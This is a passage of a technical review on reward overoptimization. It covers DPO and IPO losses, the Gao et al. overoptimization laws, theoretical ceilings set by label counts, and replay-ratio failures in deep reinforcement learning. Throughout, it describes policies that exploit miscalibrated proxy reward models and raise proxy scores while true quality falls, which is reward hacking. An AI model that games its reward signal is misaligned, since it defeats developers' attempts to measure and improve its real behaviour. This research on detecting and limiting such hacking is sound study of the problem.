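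Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified a weakness in the DPO loss in their 2024 paper *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The Bradley-Terry model can match unanimous labels only with an infinite reward gap, as in Zhu and colleagues' bandit example. A pair labeled only once always has unanimous labels, so the policy that minimizes the loss gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the value of β.

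Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy writes each half the time. People prefer A 80% of the time, which corresponds to a true reward gap of 1.4 points. The dataset contains one label, in which A won. At β = 1, the DPO loss is −log π(A). It equals 0.22 when the policy writes A 80% of the time, which is the correct rate here, but it falls to 0.05 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%, so minimizing the loss pushes the policy past 80%.

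A larger β slows this process, but the loss is still lowest when the policy writes A 100% of the time. At β = 10, the loss has already dropped from 0.69 to 0.02 when the policy writes A 60% of the time, so later updates are weak. A short run with a large β may therefore stay close to the reference policy. If B had won the label, as it would 20% of the time, the policy would move toward writing only B.

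Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that separate reward models are safer because developers regularize them, which keeps the reward gap between two responses finite. If reward model training stops at a gap of two points, for example, β again affects the policy.

They also propose a different loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. For each label, it penalizes the squared distance between

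log[π(w | x)/π_ref(w | x)] − log[π(l | x)/π_ref(l | x)]

and 1/(2β). The loss rises again if the gap overshoots the target. The table shows how often each method's best policy would write A in the example.

| β | True preferences known | DPO | Reward model stopped at a two-point gap | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 88% | 62% |
| 10 | 53% | 100% | 55% | 51% |

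IPO sets the same target for every label, whether nearly everyone would agree with it or opinion is split. At β = 1, it is therefore too cautious in this example, and if B had won, it would train the policy to favor B 62% of the time. IPO limits how far a mistaken label can move the policy but does not correct the mistake.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this difference between DPO and IPO in an experiment with three responses and three consistent labels. After 18,000 updates, DPO had settled on the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large. Their policy was a table with three parameters, so the experiment supports the mathematics but does not show how soon a language model would overfit in this way.

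### Probability for responses that nobody judged

The DPO loss also doesn't directly limit the probability of responses that appear in no label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only label ranks a above b. The loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a has some. The policy could therefore produce c, the worst response, half the time, even though the reference policy produced it only 10% of the time.

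The original RLHF objective would penalize this shift toward c unless c had a high score. The DPO loss includes only labeled responses, so no term constrains the probability of c. Liu and colleagues add a second loss that rewards the policy for reproducing good responses, such as the winners in the data. In the example, the combined loss makes the policy write only a.

Training can even make both labeled responses less probable. If the winner's probability halves while the loser's falls to a hundredth of its original value, the implied gap between them grows, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues observed this in a toy problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where they trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a branching tree. DPO, IPO and a related method,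 SLiC, all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, though the results varied considerably between runs. IPO's finite target does not prevent this, because it too constrains only the labeled pair.

### A peak within the first pass

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also ran the main experiment on how soon these methods overoptimize. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. For each model, they tried DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β, which controls how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Each run made one pass over the comparisons, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 then compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

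Quality first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, much like the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments with separate reward models. With a small β, most runs did best at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through the pass, and then got worse. By that point, the policy had trained on about 23,000 labels once each, over about 180 updates. The true peak may have come somewhat earlier or later, since there were only a few checkpoints. Each win rate came from just 256 prompts, so the margin of error is about six percentage points, but the pattern recurred across losses and model sizes. DPO and SLiC showed a similar trend with another model and dataset.

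Quality began to fall before any label had repeated, so memorization from repeated passes cannot be the cause. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes overoptimization in DPO as overfitting to the training data, in contrast to RL policies, which exploit a reward model by exploring. That description is too narrow for these runs. Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implied rewards was clearly related to the win rate, so the policies could get worse at writing summaries without getting worse at predicting labels.

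The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than the other two methods at the same β, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results only partly agree with the theory, because SLiC did about as badly as DPO even though it also stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches a fixed size. IPO's advantage may come from penalizing gaps that exceed its target.

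Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They show that part of the DPO loss acts like a KL penalty as long as the training responses resemble what the policy currently writes. Because those responses stay fixed, this restraint weakens as the policy moves away from them, which is when it is most needed. In their example with four possible responses, this part of the loss and a true KL penalty pushed the policy in similar directions when β was large, but could push it in opposing directions when β was small.

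Their remedy gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current policy is likely to write, and caps extreme weights. In their experiments, this reduced overoptimization, especially when β was small. Part of the benefit could come simply from smaller updates, because a pair loses weight when both of its responses become less probable.

### Runs that gained from more passes

The best-known example of useful repetition is Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained with DPO on about 64,000 pairs, using GPT-4's ratings as labels. The model ranked its training pairs almost perfectly after one pass, a clear sign of memorization, but the best version was trained for three. That version scored 7.34 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, compared with 7.00 for a version trained for one pass, and its win rate on a second benchmark was 91%, compared with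 86%.

GPT-4 also graded both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to give higher scores to models trained on its own output. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's scoring preferences. The benefit also depended on the reference policy. When they had trained it on example answers for more than one pass, longer DPO training made the model worse.

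*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes another case, in which the labels came from the outcomes of real events. Accuracy leveled off in the fifth pass for one 14-billion-parameter model and in the fourth for another. Labels based on outcomes don't carry a labeler's bias toward long or flattering answers, which may make repetition safer. The training also changed only a small set of added weights.

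Tiny datasets give less consistent results. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tested DPO on sonnet writing. The best result came after two passes with 97 pairs and after four with 65 pairs, but both gains were below 0.3 points on a 100-point measure of text overlap, too small to show which number of passes was best. A third set had 325 pairs but only 65 prompts, each with several rejected continuations, and training on it never improved on the starting model. One pass over that set uses each prompt five times, so the number of passes understates the repetition.

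Common practice is closer to the reward model rule. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, trained seven of its eight models with one pass of DPO and the eighth with two. It kept these settings fixed across datasets and did not test whether one pass was best.

### What the number of passes measures

The Zephyr and Reddit experiments show that the number of passes over the data is a poor guide to when to stop DPO training. A rule such as "stop after one pass" would have stopped Zephyr too early and many of the Reddit runs too late. Zephyr's three passes took about 6,000 updates, more than 30 times as many as the Reddit policies had received when they peaked. Both projects used the same peak learning rate, but their models, data, batch sizes and optimizers differed, so it isn't clear from this comparison why Zephyr could be trained for so much longer.

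For a separate reward model, the number of passes measures how often training repeats each label. In DPO, it is also a proxy for how far the policy has moved, which depends on β, the learning rate, the batch size and the size of the dataset. Doubling the number of labels, for example, doubles the updates in a pass without repeating any label. KL divergence measures the movement more directly, and in the Reddit experiments it tracked quality better than the training loss did. But no single KL limit applies to every setup, because the point at which quality peaked varied with model size and loss function.

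Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only loosely related to the quality of the responses a policy writes. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and recommends checking whether the trained policy still gives the winning responses at least as much probability as the reference policy does. In those runs, this check was more informative than the gap or the accuracy. It is not a general rule, though, because in the Reddit experiments quality initially improved while the winning responses became less probable.

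Developers using DPO therefore need to judge fresh responses from the policy several times during the first pass, because the best checkpoint may come before the pass ends. They also need to record KL divergence alongside the number of updates.

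## How much optimization a fixed set of labels supports

Developers can judge a policy's fresh responses to see when it has stopped improving, but this doesn't show how much a given number of labels could have improved it. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this limit by tracking the gold reward during optimization. A theory from 2026 relates the number of labels to the amount of KL divergence worth allowing.

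### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxy reward models with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. In most PPO runs they set the KL penalty to zero, so nothing held the policy near its starting point except PPO's own limit on the size of each update. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation. Two short formulas then described the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

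Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a governs the initial rise and b governs the later decline. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

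For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, and the gain is one standard deviation. Best-of-n sampling reaches 4 nats at about 150 samples per prompt. At 60,000 samples, 400 times as many, the formula gives a gain of only 0.66 standard deviations, about a third less than at the peak.

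For PPO, the gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1, where it equals b · d. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain reaches its peak of 1.36 at 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats. A developer would therefore need a very precise estimate of b to predict when to stop.

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same effect, so a limit in nats that suits one method does not suit the other. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the policy settled earlier, much as if they had stopped the run, but the gold reward at any given divergence did not rise. They suspect that this result depends on the training settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence when trained against the same reward model.

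### More labels or more passes

Gao and colleagues held the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons it trained on. More comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing against them brought little improvement.

One possible explanation was that training on so few labels ended after too few gradient updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by making four passes over 2,000 labels. The validation loss fell only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and the gold reward after optimization did not change. A single pass over 8,000 labels, which processes the same total number of examples, lowered the loss to 0.655 and produced a substantially higher gold reward.

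This small control is the most direct test so far of extra passes, because it measures their effect on the gold reward. Repeating the same labels did not substitute for collecting new ones. The control provides little evidence about whether extra passes do harm, since a reward model that has learned almost nothing from 2,000 labels has little that further passes could damage. The threshold of 2,000 may be specific to this setup. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer labels to get past it, which Gao and colleagues say contradicts some of their other, internal findings.

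"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found no simple rule for how a and b change with the number of labels. It found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more labels.

### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, with M labels and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

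They derive this from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. People compare M pairs of responses, and whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. The policy then chooses a suitable response using the labels, while the reference policy chooses without them and earns the average reward. If rewards are measured in standard deviations from that average, the policy's expected gain is at most

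√(2 · min[K, log(1 + 2pM)]).

The KL half of the bound follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t · R, where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference policy R has a normal distribution, so the average of e^(tR) is at most e^(t²/2). This gives

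t · gain ≤ K + t²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + t/2.

The inequality holds for every t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K), where it equals √(2K). Very good responses are rare under the reference policy, and each nat can raise their probability by only a limited amount. Aouad and colleagues trace this square-root dependence to work by Russo and Zou on selection bias in data analysis.

The label half starts by counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so choosing an unlabeled response earns the average reward of zero. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the highest gold reward among the labeled responses that suit the prompt, or zero if they are all below average. On average there are at most 2pM such responses. The quantity e^(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of e^(tR) over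 all of them, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²/2). Since e raised to an average is never more than the average of e raised to the same quantity, taking logarithms gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + t/2.

The best choice of t gives √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). This is essentially a limit on how good the best of 2pM random normal draws can be, and the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

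The table shows the resulting ceilings and the KL divergence at which the two halves of the bound are equal. Increasing the divergence past that point cannot raise the bound. The lower value of p represents labels that carry over poorly from one prompt to another.

| Labels | Ceiling, p = 1 | Halves meet at | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Halves meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.07 | 8.3 nats | 2.73 | 3.7 nats |
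| 20,000 | 4.60 | 10.6 nats | 3.46 | 6.0 nats |
| 200,000 | 5.08 | 12.9 nats | 4.07 | 8.3 nats |

At p = 1, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises the ceiling by about a tenth, from 4.60 to 5.08 standard deviations, and supports only 2.3 more nats of optimization. At $1.30 per label, the cost rises from $26,000 to $260,000. The formula does not include the number of reward queries, so scoring ten times as many responses matters only if it lets the policy move further from the reference policy.

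The ceiling is only an upper limit, so Aouad and colleagues also show what one labeling plan can achieve. The plan compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. With 20,000 error-free labels, it fully ranks 200 responses, and the best is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. With 200,000, it ranks 632, and the best averages 3.11. As M and K grow, the plan reaches at least 71% of the ceiling. It also works with noisy labels if the policy picks the response that won the largest share of its comparisons, because the loss from noise shrinks toward zero as the number of comparisons grows.

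### The fit to real reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled them in 300 separate pairs per prompt, which gave 300,000 labels. Smaller label sets covered fewer prompts, and the smallest had 600 labels from two prompts. Aouad and colleagues trained each proxy for one pass over its labels and tested it on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy at any n up to 8,192.

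They then fitted four curves to these peaks. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Returns on additional labels therefore diminish fast, but these data can't distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) predicted the peaks significantly better than log M. When they drew the labels at random from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, 33.6% of the labels changed, and √(log M) and log M again fitted about equally well. Replacing best-of-n sampling with an idealized version of KL-regularized training gave almost the same results.

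The fit is very good, but it does not confirm the theory's mechanism. Each fitted line has a free slope and starting level, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not the predicted height of the ceiling. The setup also differs from the model. Each response appeared in only one pair, and in the model such pairs cannot support a gain above 0.56 standard deviations, the average advantage of the better of two random draws, however many pairs there are. The test responses appeared in no pair, so the model would predict no gain on them. The real gains must have come from generalization, as the proxies learned features of good answers that carried over to new prompts.

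Generalization could produce a similar curve without any ceiling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes training models to summarize Reddit posts. Each doubling of the human labels from 8,000 to 64,000 raised reward model accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so accuracy rose roughly linearly with log M. If the gain from optimization depends mainly on accuracy, it would also rise roughly with log M, the curve that was hardest to rule out in the experiment.

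Best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL budget of 8.0 nats. At p = 1, the label half of the bound passes 8 nats at 1,500 labels, so for larger sets the upper bound depends on K alone. Yet the measured gain kept growing up to 300,000 labels. This does not contradict the bound, since the gains could lie well below it, but it means that something else limited them.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more training. Each update used 600 labels, so the proxy with 600 labels received one update and the proxy with 300,000 received 500. The four-pass control suggests that new labels matter more than additional updates, but it covered a much smaller range. Ten passes over 30,000 labels would also take 500 updates, and comparing the result with one pass over 300,000 would show how much of the improvement is possible by reusing labels instead of collecting new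 ones.

### Why extra passes cannot raise the ceiling but can do harm

The ceiling applies to any method of using the labels, whether a reward model trains on them for one pass or fifty, or DPO trains the policy on them directly. Extra passes can bring an undertrained reward model closer to the ceiling, but they add no comparisons, so M stays the same. This holds even if rewards are not normally distributed, because some way of using a fixed set of labels is the best possible, and repetition cannot improve on it.

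Extra passes can do harm by making the reward model less calibrated. In the model, a calibrated proxy scores each response at its posterior mean, the average gold reward of such responses given the labels. Suppose a response has won its only comparison. If labels are free of error, its posterior mean is 0.56 standard deviations above average. If people err as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts when one standard deviation equals one point, it is 0.36. Ordinary training does not limit the score this way, as the bandit example from Zhu and colleagues showed.

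Aouad and colleagues use calibrated scores in a proof step that bears directly on overoptimization. A policy trained on the labels has no other information about the rewards, so, given the labels, the expected gold reward of any response it chooses is exactly that response's posterior mean. The policy's average proxy reward therefore equals its average gold reward, and maximizing one within a KL budget also maximizes the other. A larger budget only gives the policy more options, so the expected gold reward cannot fall.

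In this model, optimization can lower the gold reward on average only if the proxy is miscalibrated. The average is over many possible sets of rewards and labels, so a calibrated proxy can still be misleading if the set is unlucky. The guarantee also assumes that the posterior mean is calculated from a correct account of how labelers make mistakes. If labelers consistently favor long answers and the calculation treats their errors as random, the scores will be wrong no matter how few passes training makes.

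Miscalibration does not always cause a decline. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every gold reward and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues analyze a less trivial case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, the gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward but never falls. It did fall in their experiments, so they conclude that such noise cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data.

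The harmful errors are large overestimates of responses that become common only under strong optimization. Suppose that 1% of a reference policy's responses are good, with proxy and gold rewards of 2. One in 10,000 is odd, with a proxy reward of 3 and a gold reward of −1. The rest score 0 on both. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages:

| Samples per prompt | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
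| 100 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 500 | 2.04 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.63 | 0.10 |

Suppose the odd type's high score comes from one mistaken label. After one pass, the reward model might score it at 1, which is still too high but below the score of a good response. The error would do almost no damage at any n, because a large sample nearly always contains a good response that outscores the odd one. If further passes raise the score to 3, the gold reward collapses at n = 10,000 but hardly changes at n = 100. The damage from excessive passes would depend on how strongly developers optimize afterwards, and a test with light optimization could miss it.

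Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how a weaker KL penalty magnifies errors in reward scores. The ideal policy weights each response by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so overrating a response by two points inflates its relative probability by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.5. The loss in gold reward depends on this factor and on whether the overrated responses are actually bad.

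Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as n grows, the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If responses with higher proxy scores have higher true rewards on average, more sampling always helps, even if the scores are on the wrong scale. The true reward is guaranteed to change direction at most once as n grows only if it changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that extends this guarantee to any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If one response in a million in the example above had a proxy reward of 4 and a gold reward of 3, the average gold reward would rise again at around a million samples.

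### Rewards that are not normal

The KL half of the bound is fairly robust. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the √(2K) limit holds whenever extreme rewards are no more common under the reference policy than under a suitable normal distribution. If they are more common, the limit is higher. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold rewards for four of their test prompts and found distributions with a longer tail on the low side. With such distributions, picking the best response usually gains less than it would with normally distributed rewards.

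Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the exact limit on reward improvement for any reward distribution. This limit equals √(2K) standard deviations when rewards are normal. In their experiments on summarization and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the limit at every KL divergence, while PPO and DPO stayed far below it, even after an extensive search over settings. The point where the two halves of the bound meet is therefore a poor stopping rule for PPO, which needs more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

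*Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained its final reward models on about 65,000 labels, for which the halves meet at 11.8 nats at p = 1. Its final PPO policies were 14 and 18 nats from the reference policy, both past that point. People still preferred the 18-nat policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, and preferred the 14-nat policy's summaries even more often.

Errors in the proxy are a separate concern from the distribution of gold rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. It proves that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward within any nonzero KL budget, however small, while being no better than the reference policy. The policy only has to produce extremely overrated responses slightly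 more often than the reference policy does.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 sequences written by a language model looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score, but using the best result 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. They show that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and a reward model that consistently overrates long answers is an obvious counterexample.

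### Pairs chosen in advance

The half of the proof about labels assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to decide which responses to compare next. Developers who collect labels in rounds violate this assumption. For example, more than 8,000 of the 65,000 labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* came from comparisons of summaries written by policies already optimized against an earlier reward model.

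The choice of comparisons can matter more than their number. In a knockout tournament with error-free labels, each comparison eliminates one response, so 20,000 labels are enough to find the best of 20,000 responses. That response averages about 4.0 standard deviations above the mean, still below the 4.60 ceiling. The fixed plan that compares every pair among 200 responses reaches 2.75, and would reach only 3.11 with ten times as many labels. However, the tournament is far more fragile with human labelers, because one mistaken label can eliminate the best response.

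### Labels from people

Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used simulated labels, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found the same rise and fall with human labelers. The labelers judged summaries from policies optimized to varying degrees against a reward model trained on about 47,000 human labels. The summaries improved under light optimization and then got worse. Under the strongest optimization, about 250 nats, the reward model's preferences ran opposite to the labelers'.

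The kind of simulated label also affects whether overoptimization shows up. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator of human feedback, compared reward models trained on human labels, on deliberately varied and noisy simulated labels, and on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt. A single human labeler disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time, while the GPT-4 labeler disagreed with its own majority only 10% of the time. Policies trained with human or noisy simulated labels eventually got worse under stronger optimization. Policies trained with the GPT-4 labels did not, which would have led developers to believe they could safely optimize for much longer.

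The human results also show that a real reward model can support far less useful optimization than a KL budget based on the logarithm of the label count would allow. *AlpacaFarm* collected human labels for about 10,000 prompts, with one pair of responses per prompt. At p = 1, the two halves of the bound meet at 9.9 nats for 10,000 labels. People preferred the starting policy's answers to those of a fixed comparison model 44% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling raised this to 51% at a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. Best-of-1,024 sampling also reached 51%, but at 5.9 nats, so 64 times as many samples produced no measurable improvement.

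## Why high replay ratios fail in deep reinforcement learning

Data is also scarce when researchers train simulated robots and game-playing agents, so they train on each step of the agent's own experience many times. In many tasks this makes the agent perform worse, and sometimes it stops learning altogether. The best-known explanation is overfitting to early data, but in later experiments much of the problem came from how these agents compute their training targets.

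### Learning from stored experience

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s'. It stores this record, called a transition, in a replay buffer and trains on random batches drawn from it. Most agents of this kind learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. This total multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, typically 0.99, for every step into the future. One network, the critic, computes Q. Another, the actor, is the policy and is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Most of the experiments below use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm of this type.

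No transition contains the true total of future rewards. Temporal-difference (TD) learning therefore builds a target from the one observed reward and the critic's own estimate for the next state:

target = r + γ · Q(s', a')

Here a' is the action the current policy would take in s'. Training reduces the square of the TD error, which is the difference between Q(s, a) and this target. Using the model's own estimates as targets in this way is called bootstrapping. A slowly updated copy of the critic usually supplies the estimate, so the target does not jump with every update.

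SAC's default replay ratio is one gradient update per step of new experience, which already involves heavy reuse because each update processes a whole batch. With 256 transitions per batch, training uses the average transition about 256 times. The uses are also spread unevenly. If the buffer keeps everything and sampling is uniform, a transition collected at step t of a run with T steps gets about

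replay ratio · batch size · log(T / t)

uses. In a run of a million steps at a ratio of one, that makes about 1,770 uses for the transition from step 1,000, but only 177 for the one from the halfway point.

Raising the replay ratio should save data because a critic still has much to learn from the data in its buffer. Each update improves one state's value estimate using the estimate for the next state, so information about a reward takes many updates to reach earlier states. Extra updates carry that information further back without new experience.

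### The priming experiments

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) gave this failure its best-known name, primacy bias, and defined it as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages all later learning.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" shows that overfitting to early data can impair later learning. In one experiment, two SAC agents controlled a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued with normal training. After almost a million further transitions, it still had not recovered.

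In another experiment, they trained an agent on the same task at nine updates per step, and it did poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a newly initialized agent with the same settings. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it. In a different task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal, one agent had learned nothing even though about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal.

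The buffer experiment suggests that a high replay ratio is not the only cause of failure, since both agents made nine updates per step. The new agent started with a large and varied buffer, whereas the failing agent had made its early updates on very little data. The ratio also matters much less in some tasks than in others. For example, a simulated cheetah learned to run reliably at 32 updates per step.

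Neither experiment measured the critic's error on held-out transitions, so neither shows overfitting in the strict sense of worse predictions on fresh data of the same kind. A network could become unable to learn for other reasons.

### Errors on held-out transitions

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, measured held-out error after testing some other explanations. They worked mainly on a task in which a simulated fish learns to swim, where high replay ratios hurt performance most. They recorded the data from one run and trained new agents on it at replay ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20, adding transitions to the buffer gradually as in live training. Higher ratios still gave worse results, and poor exploration could not explain this because none of the agents chose its own data. Higher ratios also gave worse results when the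 researchers shuffled the recording so that the mix of data no longer changed over time.

As the replay ratio increased, the TD error on held-out transitions rose. The error on training transitions fell, except at a ratio of 20. Up to a ratio of 9, this is the usual pattern of overfitting.

Li and colleagues also checked how well held-out error identifies the best of the four ratios. On the fish task, the ratio with the lowest held-out error had an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is the best and random choice would give 2.5. Choosing the ratio by each of three other measures gave average ranks between 2.2 and 2.4. Across seven tasks, held-out error had a much smaller advantage, with an average rank of 1.61 compared with 1.70 for the next best measure.

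They then trained several agents on a shared buffer, each with a different kind of regularization, and used the measure to choose which one acted. This was usually the agent with the lowest held-out error. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single regularizer. On the fish task, selecting by training error favored the agent with no regularization and led to worse results.

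Held-out TD error is harder to interpret than held-out error on preference labels, because the critic helps produce the targets. A critic that predicts zero everywhere has zero error if its agent has never found a reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the measure indicates trouble at high replay ratios but cannot by itself establish overfitting. However, they normalized the features in the critic's last layer, which helps keep value estimates from growing without limit, so the decline they observed is unlikely to be due only to exploding values.

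### Value estimates that feed on themselves

Bootstrapping can make value estimates grow without bound even when the data are accurate. Suppose a critic has a single weight w and estimates the value of one state as w and of the next state as 2w. There are no rewards, so both true values are zero. The buffer contains only the transition from the first state to the second. If the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the first state is 0.99 · 2w = 1.98w, which is always further from zero than the current estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows from a starting value of 1 to more than 11,000 after 100 updates.

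Training on a transition from the second state would stop this growth. If the episode ended there without a reward, the target for that state would be zero, and one update on it would shrink w by 40%. More updates on the original transition only increase the error.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, argue that something similar happens in real agents when data on an action are missing. The target depends on the action a' that the current policy would take, and the buffer may contain nothing like it. Because the policy favors actions with high estimated values, overestimates are especially likely to enter the targets. They can persist until the agent tries the action, and with a high replay ratio the agent makes more updates before then.

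Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More priming led to larger value estimates and a longer delay before learning began. Recovery was possible, although some agents got stuck. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that the damage is permanent, but the task was different and the buffer had ten times as many transitions.

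The critics' value estimates exploded even for state-action pairs in the buffer, which they had trained on. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 100. Overfitting should instead produce accurate estimates on the training data and inaccurate ones elsewhere.

Two interventions support this account. When Hussing and colleagues kept the policy close to the actions in the buffer during priming, the values still diverged, but much less. They also replaced the Adam optimizer, which scales each step according to recent squared gradients. Ordinary gradient descent with momentum almost eliminated the divergence, while RMSProp, which keeps Adam's scaling but drops its momentum, made it worse. This suggests that the scaling contributes to the divergence, but ordinary gradient descent also learns much more slowly, so it may be stable partly because it changes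 the network less. The result also required a smoother activation function than the usual one.

In normal training on a humanoid running task at 32 updates per step, values diverged at various times, not just near the start. A bias toward early experience would not predict this.

The proposed remedy, output feature normalization, changes only the critic's last hidden state h. It divides h by its length before the final layer applies its weights w:

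Q(s, a) = w · h / ‖h‖

The estimate then cannot exceed the length of w, so the earlier layers cannot inflate it. In the priming experiment, this change eliminated the divergence, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed.

On 15 simulated control tasks, normalized networks clearly outperformed ordinary ones at replay ratios of 8 and 32. At a ratio of 8, the normalized network matched the average performance of an ordinary network at 32 with periodic resets. But the normalized agent did slightly worse at 32 than at 8. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the lost performance, so high ratios also cause problems outside the critic. Resetting the critic as well improved performance further.

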